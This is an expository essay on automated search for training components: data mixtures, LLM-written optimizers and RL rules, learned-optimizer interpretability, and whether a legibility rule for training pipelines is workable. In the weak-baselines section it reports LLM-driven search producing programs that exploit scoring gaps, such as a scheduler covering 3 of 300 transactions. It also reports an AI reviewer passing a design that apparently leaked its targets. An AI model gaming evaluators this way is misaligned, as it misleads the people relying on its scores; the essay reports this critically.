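Xie and colleagues used a proxy model with 280 million parameters to set the training data proportions for a model with 8 billion. On the Pile, a public collection of text, the large model needed 2.6 times fewer steps to reach the accuracy of a model trained with the default proportions. Its final accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher.

Default proportions are an easy baseline to beat. On a second collection, Xie and colleagues compared DoReMi with proportions tuned on downstream tasks, and DoReMi only matched them, though it did so without using those tasks. A developer who already had the tuned proportions would gain no performance by switching. The compute multiplier for searched proportions could be 2.6 against a default and close to 1 against a careful choice. The tuned proportions also came from trial and error, so this result doesn't show how well round numbers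 chosen by an experienced engineer would do.

DoReMi's final shares are averages, so they don't show how much the shares changed during the run. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that the shares can oscillate substantially because the loss on any one batch of text is noisy. The proxy model may have to train on a large part of the training data before the shares settle, so the search can take a lot of compute.

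In *RegMix* (2024), the developer trains many small models on random data mixtures and fits a regression that predicts a chosen loss from the proportions. A computer then uses the regression to predict the loss for many untested mixtures and picks the one with the lowest predicted loss, which the developer uses to train the large model. In one example, the small models train on Hacker News, GitHub and a philosophy archive, and the regression predicts their loss on the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

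Later methods mostly try to predict better or spend less:

- *TiKMiX* (2025) replaces the simple assumption that each source contributes separately with a set of decision trees, which can allow for interactions between sources.
- *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) avoids training a new proxy for each mixture. It averages the parameters of component models in the proposed proportions, then tests the merged model.
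- *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) treats the problem as a designed experiment, in which researchers vary the proportions and measure how the loss responds.

A developer can use a fitted response to see roughly how the loss would change with a little more code or a little less web text. This comes closer to explaining the choice of mixture than a list of shares does. In every case, though, the final run needs only the list, so the developer can delete the proxies, the merged models and the decision trees.

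A list of data shares that works well for a small model may work badly for a large one. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) attributes this problem to differences in how often training repeats the data. Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens of mathematics and gives mathematics a 10% share. A trial on 5 billion tokens uses only half a billion tokens of mathematics and repeats none. A full run on a trillion tokens needs 100 billion, so the model reads the same mathematics ten times. The trial doesn't show how well that repetition would work.

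Even a list of two data proportions can mislead an auditor about what a model learned from. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) describes training runs in which mathematics made up half of the sampled text but only 43.58% of the tokens that counted towards the loss. When mathematics made up 12.5% of the sampled text, it made up 9.93% of those tokens. The training software masked some tokens, leaving them out of the loss, and it masked a larger share of the mathematics tokens. An auditor therefore needs the masking rules as well as the proportions.

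### Programs written by language models

Chen and colleagues changed programs at random. Newer systems have a language model make the changes, so more of them make sense. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. It keeps a population of programs, has language models write variations on them, and scores each variation with an automatic evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple, usually poor, first program. People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

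AlphaEvolve produces code or numbers, but people disagree about how understandable these are. *ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a competing system, calls AlphaEvolve's improvements to chip layout and data-centre scheduling "black-box". It makes a similar complaint about the system's best-known result, a set of coefficients for multiplying matrices faster, because no human can explain why they are optimal. However, anyone can check that the coefficients give the right product. People can read both the code and the coefficients, so the complaint seems to be that nobody can explain why they work so well. A legibility rule for training would not cover a scheduling program that affects only the cost of computing and not the trained model, because such a program is outside the training pipeline.

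Other researchers have used language models to search for update rules. *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four AI agents. The first proposes hypotheses, the second turns them into programs, the third tests the programs and the fourth reviews the results. The programs must use a small special-purpose language, so software can reject invalid ones before any training. When the search stalls, the system can add new operations to the language.

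Its best product, RS-MR, builds on Muon. It gives every row of the momentum matrix the same size before applying Muon's matrix step, then divides the update into blocks and shrinks those it has less reason to trust. One of the factors that shrink a block is

$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\cos/0.15}},$$

where cos measures how well the proposed update agrees with the current gradient, from −1 to 1. At 0.3 the factor is 0.88, so most of the update survives. At −0.3 it is 0.12. A second factor changes more slowly and depends on how well the momentum has agreed with recent gradients.

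RS-MR also divides the whole update by a damping term, $1 + 0.3\,\sigma(r/0.1)$, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function and $r$ measures the size of the squared momentum. Li and colleagues describe the term as protection against excessively large updates. But a reader can work out by hand that, because $r$ is never negative, the term always lies between 1.15 and 1.3 before any clipping. When the momentum is small, the term stays close to 1.15, which has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate by about 13%.

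Li and colleagues tested RS-MR on a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and 3.15 billion tokens of text:

| Optimizer | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| RS-MR | 0.7984 |
| Muon | 0.8029 |
| AdamW | 0.8984 |
| Lion | 0.9201 |

RS-MR's result was 0.57% better than Muon's and needed only 0.39% more optimizer memory. It was ahead of Muon at every checkpoint. AdamW's result was 12% worse than Muon's, which is hard to reconcile with Wen and colleagues' finding that Muon is only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW for models of a similar size. Li and colleagues don't mention tuning each optimizer separately, and nanochat, which they used for the test, comes set up for Muon. The run was also short for a model of this size, and Wen and colleagues warn that differences between optimizers look larger early in training.

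RS-MR's margin over Muon may also be slightly overstated, because Li and colleagues chose it from the candidates partly for its performance in long training runs, and the reported gain comes from the same kind of run. They explain what each part of RS-MR does but leave the theoretical reason for its advantage over Muon to future work. Under the broad rule, a regulator would have to decide whether explanations of the parts are enough.

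Mroueh, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *CliffSearch*, offer a rare test of whether requiring reasons makes a search less effective. In one mode, the language model had to write a theory for every optimizer it proposed. In the other it wrote only code and a short summary of the design. Mroueh and colleagues also tried two sets of instructions, one brief and one that prescribed the agents' work in more detail, which led to a stricter review of originality. The table gives the average loss of the best new optimizer that passed review:

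| Instructions | Theory and code | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1.7782 | 1.7659 |
| Detailed | 2.8728 | 3.7632 |

With the brief instructions, requiring a theory made almost no difference. With the detailed ones, the mode that required a theory did much better, although neither mode beat Adam. Mroueh and colleagues ran each search only once, so chance could explain either difference. Each search had just eight candidates at a time and three generations after the first. The code-only mode also required a prose explanation, so the two modes differed less than their names suggest. The results give no sign that requiring a theory makes the search perform worse, but a theory written by the same language model may not correctly explain why an optimizer works.

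The comparison with Adam is also weak. Adam scored 2.4420 in the runs with brief instructions, much worse than both discoveries, but Mroueh and colleagues gave every optimizer the same settings. Wen and colleagues showed experimentally that using the same settings can easily reverse a ranking.

When the same system searched for a new architecture component, the best design from the code-only mode had a loss of 0.00733 on unseen passages of Shakespeare, predicted one character at a time. That would mean giving the correct next character a typical probability of 99.3%, which isn't credible for text the model has never read. The new component probably let the model see the characters it was supposed to predict. The best of the starting designs had a loss of 4.8555, which is also suspicious because it is worse than spreading the probability evenly over 100 characters. Readable code is no protection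 if nobody questions numbers like these. The AI reviewer gave the new design full marks for correctness, and Mroueh and colleagues present it as one of their most important discoveries.

Language models have also written update rules for reinforcement learning, which could give developers a readable alternative to DiscoRL. Searching for such rules at random takes a lot of compute. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) left direct program search out of its experiments partly because Lion's search evaluated about 30,000 programs per run, and each evaluation in reinforcement learning usually needs a compute-heavy simulation. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus propose complete rules and tested each one with 25 training runs on simple control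 tasks. A ten-generation search took about 300 hours on four GPUs.

To encourage new ideas, Sygkounas and colleagues forbade the standard techniques of reinforcement learning during the search. After they tuned the constants, the best rules were competitive with PPO, DQN and other established algorithms on several tasks. The choice of language model mattered a lot. Before tuning, rules from GPT-5.2 scored between 0.65 and 0.69, on a scale where 1 is the top reference score, while rules from Claude 4.5 Opus scored between 0.37 and 0.47. None of these tasks resembles the long Atari runs in which DiscoRL did best, so it's too early to say whether readable programs could replace DiscoRL.

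### Weak baselines

A search system can look impressive because nobody has tried something simpler with the same budget. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tried two simple methods on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on. For the first, they asked a language model for many separate programs and kept the best. For the second, they generated programs in batches and showed the model a random selection of earlier ones that had run successfully. They compared both with ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, giving each method $20 per problem.

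The first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second did so on six. The second also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably with a much smaller budget. The elaborate machinery in these systems clearly added less than their designers might have hoped, though the exact counts are uncertain because Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

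The way people set up a problem mattered more. On one problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three of their methods then reached 0.3482. Hints from experts also helped. ShinkaEvolve found the best known arrangement of circles packed into a square in all three runs with a detailed prompt about the problem, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. If researchers give such hints to their own system but not to its rival, they will credit the search with knowledge that came from people.

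Iterative search is sometimes worth the compute. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, compared 12 iterative designs with repeated independent requests, giving each the same number of tokens. On each of five tasks, several iterative designs beat the independent requests. But the winning designs differed from task to task, and on a circle-packing problem the independent requests usually did better. A developer who doesn't know in advance which design will win has to spend compute trying several. Sakarvadia and colleagues got more consistent gains by making independent requests first and then improving the best results, which raised the scores of established systems by 2–21%.

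The number of attempts can distort a comparison even when both sides use the same method. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three search systems 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 rounds per run. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud providers, the expected scores were as follows, in thousandths, with higher being better:

| System | One run | Best of 40 runs |
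|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |

EvoX came last with one run and first with 40. Its score rose by 53% only because it had more runs. If researchers compared the best of 40 EvoX runs with a single run of another method, they could claim a large improvement even if the two methods were equally good. The same can happen when a company tests hundreds of searched settings against one set of defaults.

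More attempts also gave the systems more chances to exploit mistakes in the scoring. On a task about scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, while EvoX's best scored 4,386. Oved and colleagues found that AdaEvolve's program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. The evaluator checked the schedule for repeated or invalid entries but not for missing ones. OpenEvolve's best program exploited the same gap by leaving out about 45 transactions, so of the three winning programs, only EvoX's scheduled all 300.

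## How far a running network can be understood or replaced by a readable rule

A developer who had to give up a running network would lose less if people could first work out what the network had learned and write it down as a formula or short program. An explanation alone wouldn't satisfy the narrow rule, but it can lead to a readable replacement, as it has for at least one small network.

### Known techniques inside learned optimizers

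In 2021, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues analyzed four learned optimizers in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*. Each was a recurrent network that took only the gradient as input and was meta-trained on a single small task. The hardest task was training a model with 82,250 parameters to recognize handwritten digits. On its own task, every learned optimizer beat Adam, plain momentum and RMSProp, a rule that scales each step by the typical size of recent gradients. The comparison was fair because the researchers had chosen the settings of the hand-written rules from 2,500 random combinations.

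The researchers plotted the change in a parameter against the gradient, holding the optimizer's memory fixed, to see what the optimizer does at a given moment. On this plot, gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens the line at both ends. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and RMSProp changes its slope. The plots for the learned optimizers showed all of these effects.

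They also studied how the memory changes from step to step. On three of the four tasks it settled at a single resting point. Near that point the network behaved almost like a set of separate running averages, each following

$$v_{k+1} = \beta\,v_k + \alpha\,g + \text{constant},$$

where $g$ is the gradient, $\beta$ is the fraction of the old value that the average keeps and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. This is ordinary momentum. For some of the optimizers they trained, $\beta$ exactly matched the best hand-tuned momentum setting, and performance matched too.

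On two tasks, the network's memory drifted from its starting state even without a gradient, and the learning rate changed as it drifted. The network had in effect learned a learning-rate schedule, a planned change in the learning rate during training. Large gradients also moved the memory into states with a lower learning rate. RMSProp has a similar effect but produces it differently.

The results were less clear on the digit task, where several running averages together acted as momentum and the optimizer seemed to use different learning rates for different layers. Maheswaranathan and colleagues warn that their finding about the different learning rates is only a correlation, and that they don't fully understand how the mechanisms fit together. Someone who knows that a network uses momentum and clipping can guess roughly how it will respond to a large gradient, but still has to run the network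 to find its next update.

### The audit of Disco103

Luo's audit of Disco103, from September 2026, tests cause and effect more directly. The audit leaves the rule's weights alone and changes only the memory that it carries from one update to the next. Luo did this in four ways:

- Erasing: resetting the memory to zero after every update.
- Freezing: saving the memory at some point in a run and restoring that version after every later update.
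- Transplanting: starting a new agent with the memory from another run, then letting it change normally.
- Clamping: transplanting a memory and restoring it after every update, so that it never changes.

Most of the tests used Catch, a simple game of catching a falling ball. Luo multiplied all the rewards by a constant between 0.001 and 1,000. Disco103 passed at a given scale if the agent got at least 80% of the way from random play to perfect play. With its normal memory, it passed at every scale, but with its memory erased, it passed only at scales from 1 to 1,000. The memory therefore matters in this game when rewards are small.

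The size of the effect depends on the game. In a longer version of Catch, the usable range spanned three powers of ten with the memory and two without it. In a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, erasing the memory didn't narrow the range.

Freezing the memory did much less harm than erasing it. In a larger version of Catch, Disco103 scored 0.97 with a normal memory, 0.95 with a memory frozen after 400 updates and 0.79 with no memory. Most of what the memory contributes in this game seems to be in place early.

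For the transplants, Luo took memories from agents that had trained for 400 updates with very small or very large rewards. The new agents in this table all had very small rewards:

| Rewards of the agent that supplied the memory | Score if the memory can change | Score if Luo clamps it |
|---|---|---|
| Very small (× 0.001) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Very large (× 1,000) | 0.53 | 0.02 |

Clamping the memory so that the rule can't revise it ruins training only if the memory is unsuitable. When the new agent's rewards were very large, however, clamping even an unsuitable memory did no measurable extra harm.

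Luo also found that it is easy to credit a network with an effect that comes from outside it. After the controls in Catch were reversed, Disco103 appeared to recover much better than DQN, but DQN was still learning from a large store of experience collected before the reversal. When Luo cut that store to the size of Disco103's, DQN did slightly better than Disco103.

These interventions show when the memory matters, but not what its numbers represent or how the network turns them into targets. The results also don't cover the full Atari games for which Disco103 is best known. All 30 of Luo's runs on Atari Pong stayed near the lowest possible score, so the agents had no skill for the memory to affect. Applying the same method to OPEN, a learned optimizer for reinforcement learning, showed a clear benefit from memory in only one of six comparisons. An auditor could use results like these to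 choose which conditions to test before a training run, but not to calculate an update.

### A network rewritten as a formula

PPO, the hand-written rule that Disco103 outperformed, uses two quantities for each action. The ratio $r$ is the agent's new probability of taking the action divided by the old one. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the action turned out than the agent expected. If $A$ is positive, PPO pushes $r$ up until it passes a fixed limit.

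In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) replaced the part of PPO that discourages large policy changes with a small network, and called the result Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO). The network had one layer of 128 units, and its eight inputs were all simple functions of $r$ and $A$. They started it close to PPO and restricted it to a family of penalties for which theory guarantees that each ideal update improves the agent. Meta-training took two days on four GPUs and used a single task, teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk.

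Because the network depends on only two quantities, Lu and colleagues could plot its whole behaviour as a coloured map. They found two consistent differences from PPO. For actions that looked good, the network reduced the encouragement gradually instead of cutting it off at a limit. For actions that looked bad, it lowered the probability only so far and then pushed it back up. They wrote a formula with the same two features and named it Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). The agent's objective for each action is $rA$ minus the penalty

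$$f(r,A)=\begin{cases}\max\!\big(0,\;(r-1)A-2\tanh\frac{(r-1)A}{2}\big) & A\ge 0\\[4pt] \max\!\big(0,\;A\ln r-0.6\tanh\frac{A\ln r}{0.6}\big) & A<0.\end{cases}$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. A reader can work out the formula's consequences with calculus. For an action with an advantage of 1, 94% of the original encouragement remains once the action is 1.5 times as likely as before, and 42% remains once it is three times as likely. For an advantage of −1, the formula lowers the probability to about 56% of its old value and counteracts any further drop. The agent therefore keeps trying actions that look poor, so it can discover whether some are better than they seemed.

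The formula matched the network, and both beat PPO on most of the simulated robot tasks, although the network had trained on only one of them and nobody retuned the settings. Lu and colleagues had left some sharp spikes in the network's map near $r=1$ out of the formula because adding them didn't help. They suspect the spikes came from the network's design and had no useful function.

A developer forbidden to use LPO would therefore lose nothing by switching to DPO. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because people had supplied the surrounding algorithm and a good starting point. A version of the network that had to learn the penalty from scratch did much worse. Most running networks also have too many inputs for their behaviour to be shown on a single map.

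### Symbolic distillation

When a network has too many inputs to plot, software can search for a formula that approximates it. In *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) applied this method, called symbolic distillation, to learned optimizers. They first meta-trained a network, then ran it on practice tasks and recorded its inputs and outputs. A search program built formulas from a list of operations, such as addition, division, square roots and tanh. It repeatedly altered the formulas and kept those that best reproduced the recorded outputs. Testing a formula this way takes little compute because the program only compares numbers and doesn't train a model.

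One formula extracted from a recurrent optimizer was

$$\Delta x_t = 0.013\,e^{-0.835\,\operatorname{asinh}(t)}\left(\operatorname{erfc}\Big(\sinh(g_t)+\sum_{i=0}^{19}c_i\tanh(g_{t-i})\Big)-1\right),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and the 20 values $c_i$ are fitted constants. It looks forbidding, but its parts are familiar. The factor in front shrinks over time, from about 0.001 at step 10 to 0.00002 at step 1,000, so it acts as a learning-rate schedule. The sum over past gradients is a form of momentum. The function erfc minus 1 always lies between −1 and 1, which clips the update. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found the same three techniques by inspection.

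Zheng and colleagues tested the method on hand-written rules whose formulas they already knew. The search recovered gradient descent perfectly in 49 seconds. For momentum, the recovered formula explained 97% of the variation in the outputs. For Adam, the search took nearly 15 minutes and the formula explained 89%. Because the search added unnecessary terms even to a rule as short as Adam, a formula extracted from a network may make the network look more complicated than it is.

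The formulas worked slightly worse than the networks they came from. On a small digit classifier, the loss rose from 0.08 to 0.09 for the network that was easiest to describe and from 0.19 to 0.33 for the hardest, though individual runs varied widely.

A formula can make up for this loss if it needs few enough computing resources to be trained further. Zheng and colleagues took the formula from the easiest network and tuned its constants on an image model with 23.5 million parameters. Tuning the recurrent optimizers on that model would have been too demanding for a single GPU. The tuned formula trained the model to 95.40% accuracy, barely above the 95.31% reached by the best of 12 versions of gradient descent with momentum. The formula is a weighted sum with dozens of fitted weights, so a reader can calculate its output but would struggle to give a reason for each weight.

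### Five methods compared

Goldie, Wang and three colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these approaches in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025). They took several components of reinforcement learning and tried to produce each one in five ways:

- a network that they meta-trained, in most cases by evolution
- a second network of the same size that learned to imitate the first
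- an imitating network with layers half as wide
- a formula that a search program fitted to the first network's outputs
- a program by a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which started from a hand-written rule and saw how its earlier attempts had scored

The simplest component was LPO's penalty. The next was a basic learned optimizer with eight inputs: the parameter, its gradient and six running averages. OPEN has about 20 inputs because it also receives information such as training progress, the parameter's depth in the network and whether the neuron it feeds has gone inactive. The team tested one version of OPEN with a memory and one without. The last component was LPG, a forerunner of DiscoRL. LPG has about 200,000 parameters and a memory.

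They meta-trained the memoryless components either on the walking robot or on four small Atari-like games, then tested them on ten environments, most of which were not used in meta-training. They tested each finished rule on 16 random seeds but meta-trained it only once, so luck could explain some of the differences.

| Component | Imitating networks | Extracted formula | Language model's program |
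|---|---|---|---|
| LPO's penalty | About as good as the original, sometimes slightly better on new tasks | About as good as the original | Worse on the training tasks, best on new ones |
| Basic optimizer, 8 inputs | No rescue where the original had failed | Poor, with invalid numbers on some new tasks | Clearly best on both |
| OPEN without memory | Same size slightly better in one case, smaller size sometimes worse | Failed | Failed |
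| OPEN with memory | Poor | Not tried | Better than the original on new tasks |
| LPG | Better on average, with wide uncertainty | Not tried | Not tried, for lack of a rule to start from |

The team also rated the methods overall, judging readability subjectively:

| Method | Experience needed to find a rule | Time to find it | Time to run it | Readability | Ability to handle complex components |
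|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | High | Slow | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Imitating network, same size | No extra | Slow | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Imitating network, smaller | No extra | Medium | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Extracted formula | No extra | Medium to slow | Fast | Medium | Bad |
| Language model's program | Low | Fast | Fast | Good | Medium |

Readable rules did about as well as the networks or better when there were few inputs. Language models wrote most of the successful rules, and the extracted formulas did well only on LPO's penalty. The formulas were also harder to read because they contained many unexplained constants, whereas the language model described its proposals in plain words. The team recommends asking a language model for a program rather than extracting a formula whenever there is a good hand-written rule to start from.

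Formula search fails with many inputs because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially. A formula is a tree in which each operation joins two smaller formulas and the tips are inputs. With four operations to choose from, $v$ inputs and $n$ operations in the formula, there are

$$C_n\,4^n\,v^{\,n+1}$$

possibilities, where $C_n$ is the number of shapes the tree can have. Eight inputs allow about 16,000 formulas with two operations, 1.3 million with three and 11 billion with five. Twenty inputs allow 2.8 trillion with five. Many of these are equivalent, such as $a+b$ and $b+a$, but the growth remains exponential. A formula that uses each of 20 inputs just once needs at least 19 operations. The search never got close to that for OPEN and settled on simple formulas whose output hardly changed.

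A network with memory is even harder to replace with a readable rule. Zheng and colleagues could replace the memory of a one-input optimizer with its last 20 gradients. LPG has 19 inputs, so the same approach would need 380 variables, and the team considered such a search hopeless.

The language model had a different problem with OPEN. It received a description of every input, but many of its programs produced errors, and it couldn't combine the extra information into a good optimizer.

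Tuning also explains a good deal of the advantage in some of the readable rules' wins. The optimizers that the language model wrote had an adjustable learning rate, which the team set for each test environment by tuning the hand-written starting rule there. The networks had no such setting. The winning program for OPEN with memory was very similar to Adam and used the extra inputs only to vary the learning rate between layers. That result is therefore close to a comparison between a tuned Adam and a network that had never seen the new tasks, and it does not show that the language model had captured what OPEN had learned. A developer who can do a few trial runs would still be better off with the readable rule in those environments.

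### Newer language models

Language models have improved greatly since o3-mini, so its failure on OPEN may no longer indicate what current models can do. None of the 2026 studies below repeats that test with a stronger model, but they give some idea of what has changed.

In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write components for many areas of machine learning, then tested the components on datasets the models had not seen. The best of the three, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced working code in 71% of attempts when writing one component and 41% when writing all of them at once. None of the models wrote components that consistently beat the standard ones. Common failures were syntax errors and code that worked only for the datasets used in development. Handling many parts together was still difficult,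 though none of these models was among the strongest at the time.

GPT-5.2 did better in Sygkounas and colleagues' search for complete reinforcement-learning rules. One of its rules, CG-FPD, scored 248 on a simulated swimming task, compared with 95 for PPO. On a walking task it scored 1,604, compared with 3,163 for PPO and 4,595 for SAC, another established algorithm. The tuning after the search may have helped here too. Sygkounas and colleagues say their rules recombine known mechanisms and contain no fundamentally new kind of update.

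CG-FPD also shows that readable code can contain a running network. The program trains a second network to predict what will happen next, uses it to plan a few steps ahead, and trains the agent to copy the plans. PPO similarly trains a network alongside the agent to estimate future rewards. A legibility rule would have to treat such helper networks as part of the model being trained, or it would forbid PPO as well.

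Two further studies report gains from readable rules but do not compare them with a network. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), language-model agents started from GRPO, a hand-written algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning. They tested 64 variations and found some that substantially improved mathematical reasoning. This is the only one of these searches applied to reinforcement learning for language models. *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (2026) describes a search for formulas that was given parts of existing optimizers, such as Adam's running averages. Its formulas beat the best tuned optimizer in 25 of 30 small cases. However, the winning formulas differed from problem to problem, and the method has not been tested on large networks or in repeated runs.

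Newer language models still tend to stay close to the designs people give them. Mroueh and colleagues had Claude search for optimizers from three starting points, Muon, Adam and AdamW, and all four winning designs were variants of Muon. Their similarity to a known design makes them easier to understand, but a language model that mostly refines human designs may miss things a network has learned that people haven't thought of.

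All these replacements are for update rules and similar components, which take a modest number of inputs, whereas a reward model or neural quality classifier takes whole documents as input. *SymTorch* (2026), a tool for symbolic distillation, has replaced one to seven layers of a language model with formulas, which made the model 2–19% faster. The other layers remained a neural network, so a reward model treated this way would still be a running network.

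A better replacement already exists for quality classifiers. Reflection AI distilled a language model's judgments into a readable table of word weights, which did well except on deliberately difficult documents. A reward model is harder to replace this way, because whether an answer is correct or helpful depends on much more than which words it contains.

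## Which kind a legibility rule should forbid

People can rarely rewrite a running network as a readable rule, so a developer who obeys a ban usually has to give up whatever the network added. Whether that sacrifice is worthwhile depends on what the ban would protect against. Supporters of the narrow rule can argue from three premises:

- Reviewers can vet a part of the pipeline only if they can trace how it turns inputs into outputs.
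- A running network responds to situations that arise during training, so nobody can read its behaviour beforehand.
- A readable part behaves as its text describes, whatever its origin.

If all of this is true, a developer should keep neural networks out of the training pipeline but may use the readable results of an automated search as freely as code that an engineer wrote. But there are good objections to every premise, and some point towards a rule that sorts components differently.

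### Testing what nobody can trace

People approve many things whose workings they can't trace. Doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown what it did. A network is easier to experiment on than a patient, because developers can run it millions of times, change one input at a time and interfere with its internal state, as Luo did with Disco103's memory.

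Suppose a fraction $f$ of a network's outputs are bad in some definite way, and the developer checks $n$ of them at random. The chance of finding no bad output is $(1-f)^n$, which is about 5% when $f = 3/n$. If a million checks find no bad output, the developer can be fairly confident that fewer than three outputs in a million are bad. But a learned optimizer that trains a model with 124 million parameters for 19,074 steps produces about 2.4 trillion outputs, so a rate of three per million would mean about seven million bad ones.

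Most of these bad outputs would do little harm, since each one changes a single parameter slightly. A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the tests resemble the real run, but developers usually test learned optimizers on smaller models and shorter runs than the ones they care about.

Someone who reads Lion's formula can do better, because it limits how far any gradient can move a parameter, including gradients nobody thought to test.

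A developer can also get some guarantees of this kind for a network by surrounding it with readable code. For example, Celo2's rescaling step lets a reader work out how far the parameters will move overall, but not in which direction. The premise about tracing is therefore too strong, because people can establish some properties of a part they can't trace. A regulator would have to ask, for each network, whether those properties are the important ones.

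### Networks that finish before training starts

AdamW also responds to situations that arise during training, but a reader can calculate its response in advance. So the premise about unforeseen situations is about whether a reader can predict the response.

It also doesn't apply to every running network. A quality classifier, a PDF transcriber and a teacher that writes textbook pages can all finish their work before training starts. Nobody can predict what they would do with a new document, but once they finish they process no more documents, and the developer can inspect any of the outputs that training will use.

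Suppose a classifier drops a billion documents, and reviewers read a random 10,000 of them without finding one that it should have kept. They can be fairly confident that the classifier wrongly dropped fewer than 300,000. Because the sample comes from the classifier's actual decisions, the result applies to the real run. Reviewers can also look for particular kinds of error, for example by counting how many pages in a certain dialect the classifier dropped.

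Reward models are much harder to check this way because the model being trained adapts to them. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives a high score to one answer in 100,000. A developer who tests it on 10,000 random answers has a 90% chance of missing the problem. If the model being trained then makes 100 million attempts, it will produce such answers about 1,000 times by chance. Each time, reinforcement learning makes similar answers more likely, so they soon stop being rare and the developer's test no longer represents the answers the model gives.

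The premise therefore gives a strong reason to forbid networks that act inside the training loop, and a weaker one to forbid networks that only prepare data. The narrow rule, which forbids only the first kind, would still be hard to follow because reward models for conversation are among the hardest parts to replace.

### How aviation treats software tools

Aircraft manufacturers have a similar problem. Their engineers use software tools to write and check aircraft software, and an error in a tool could end up in the aircraft. The industry addresses this with tool qualification, a process for showing that a tool is reliable enough for a particular project. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts the industry's standards as one way to qualify tools.

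The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains these standards, though it is educational material and not official policy. Under the standards, a manufacturer doesn't have to qualify a tool if someone verifies its output independently of the tool. This applies to both code and parameter data (files of settings). The Forum's example is the compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Even safety-critical projects typically use unqualified compilers, because the engineers test the resulting software.

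The treatment of parameter data is a reason to allow artifacts found by automated search, as the narrow rule does. A list of data proportions is a file of settings, and people who can verify the list have less need to understand the search that produced it. The same reasoning would permit some networks that run inside training. For example, a person can compare a PDF transcriber's output with the original page, so a rule modelled on aviation would allow the transcriber if the developer made that comparison carefully enough.

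There has to be something to check the output against, however. Pothon, in *Dissimilar tools*, explains that verification must satisfy all the objectives that apply to the output, whether people do the checking or other tools do. Few running networks have outputs that anyone could verify so completely:

| Network | What a checker could use | What would remain unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| PDF transcriber | The original page | Little |
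| Teacher that writes mathematics problems with answers | A program that checks the answers | The choice of topics and wording |
| Quality classifier | Human judgments on a sample | Whether the judges' idea of quality is right |
| Learned optimizer | Whether the loss falls | What else the update changes |
| Reward model for conversation | Human ratings on a sample | The unusual answers that training will find |

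The standards also require more of tools that could do more harm. Most tools can overlook an error but can't introduce one, and they need to meet only 14 objectives. The Forum calls their qualification "a full black box approach" because the manufacturer doesn't have to document how the tool was developed. A tool has to meet 76 objectives if it writes source code for the most critical software and nobody reviews that code against the design.

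Nearly all networks that run inside training resemble the code-writing tool, since their outputs go directly into the trained model. A network that only flags suspicious documents and leaves the decision to a person who reads them is more like a checking tool, so the narrow rule could reasonably exempt it. But the exemption would be meaningless if the person accepted every suggestion.

According to another paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, if aviation manufacturers use one tool to develop or verify another, and nobody verifies the first tool's output, they must qualify the first tool too. This applies at every level of qualification except the lowest. An equivalent requirement for AI would be hard to meet. For example, Reflection AI trained its quality classifier on another language model's judgments, so a thorough auditor would want to know how that model's developer trained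 it and what scored its answers.

The analogy fails at the final test, where engineers can compare an aircraft's software with detailed written requirements. No such requirements exist for everything a language model might be asked, and passing tests doesn't show how the model will behave outside those tests. Bodkin and colleagues similarly note that the rules for nuclear operators and drug manufacturers certify people's knowledge of systems whose principles are well understood. A developer therefore can't claim the compiler's exemption for a whole training pipeline by testing the finished model. The exemption makes sense only for individual parts whose outputs people can check.

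### Readable parts with unread effects

The third premise, that a readable part behaves as its text describes, is true of the part's own output but not of its effect on the model. A reader can work out from the line "40% code" how many tokens of code the model will see, but not how the model will answer a medical question.

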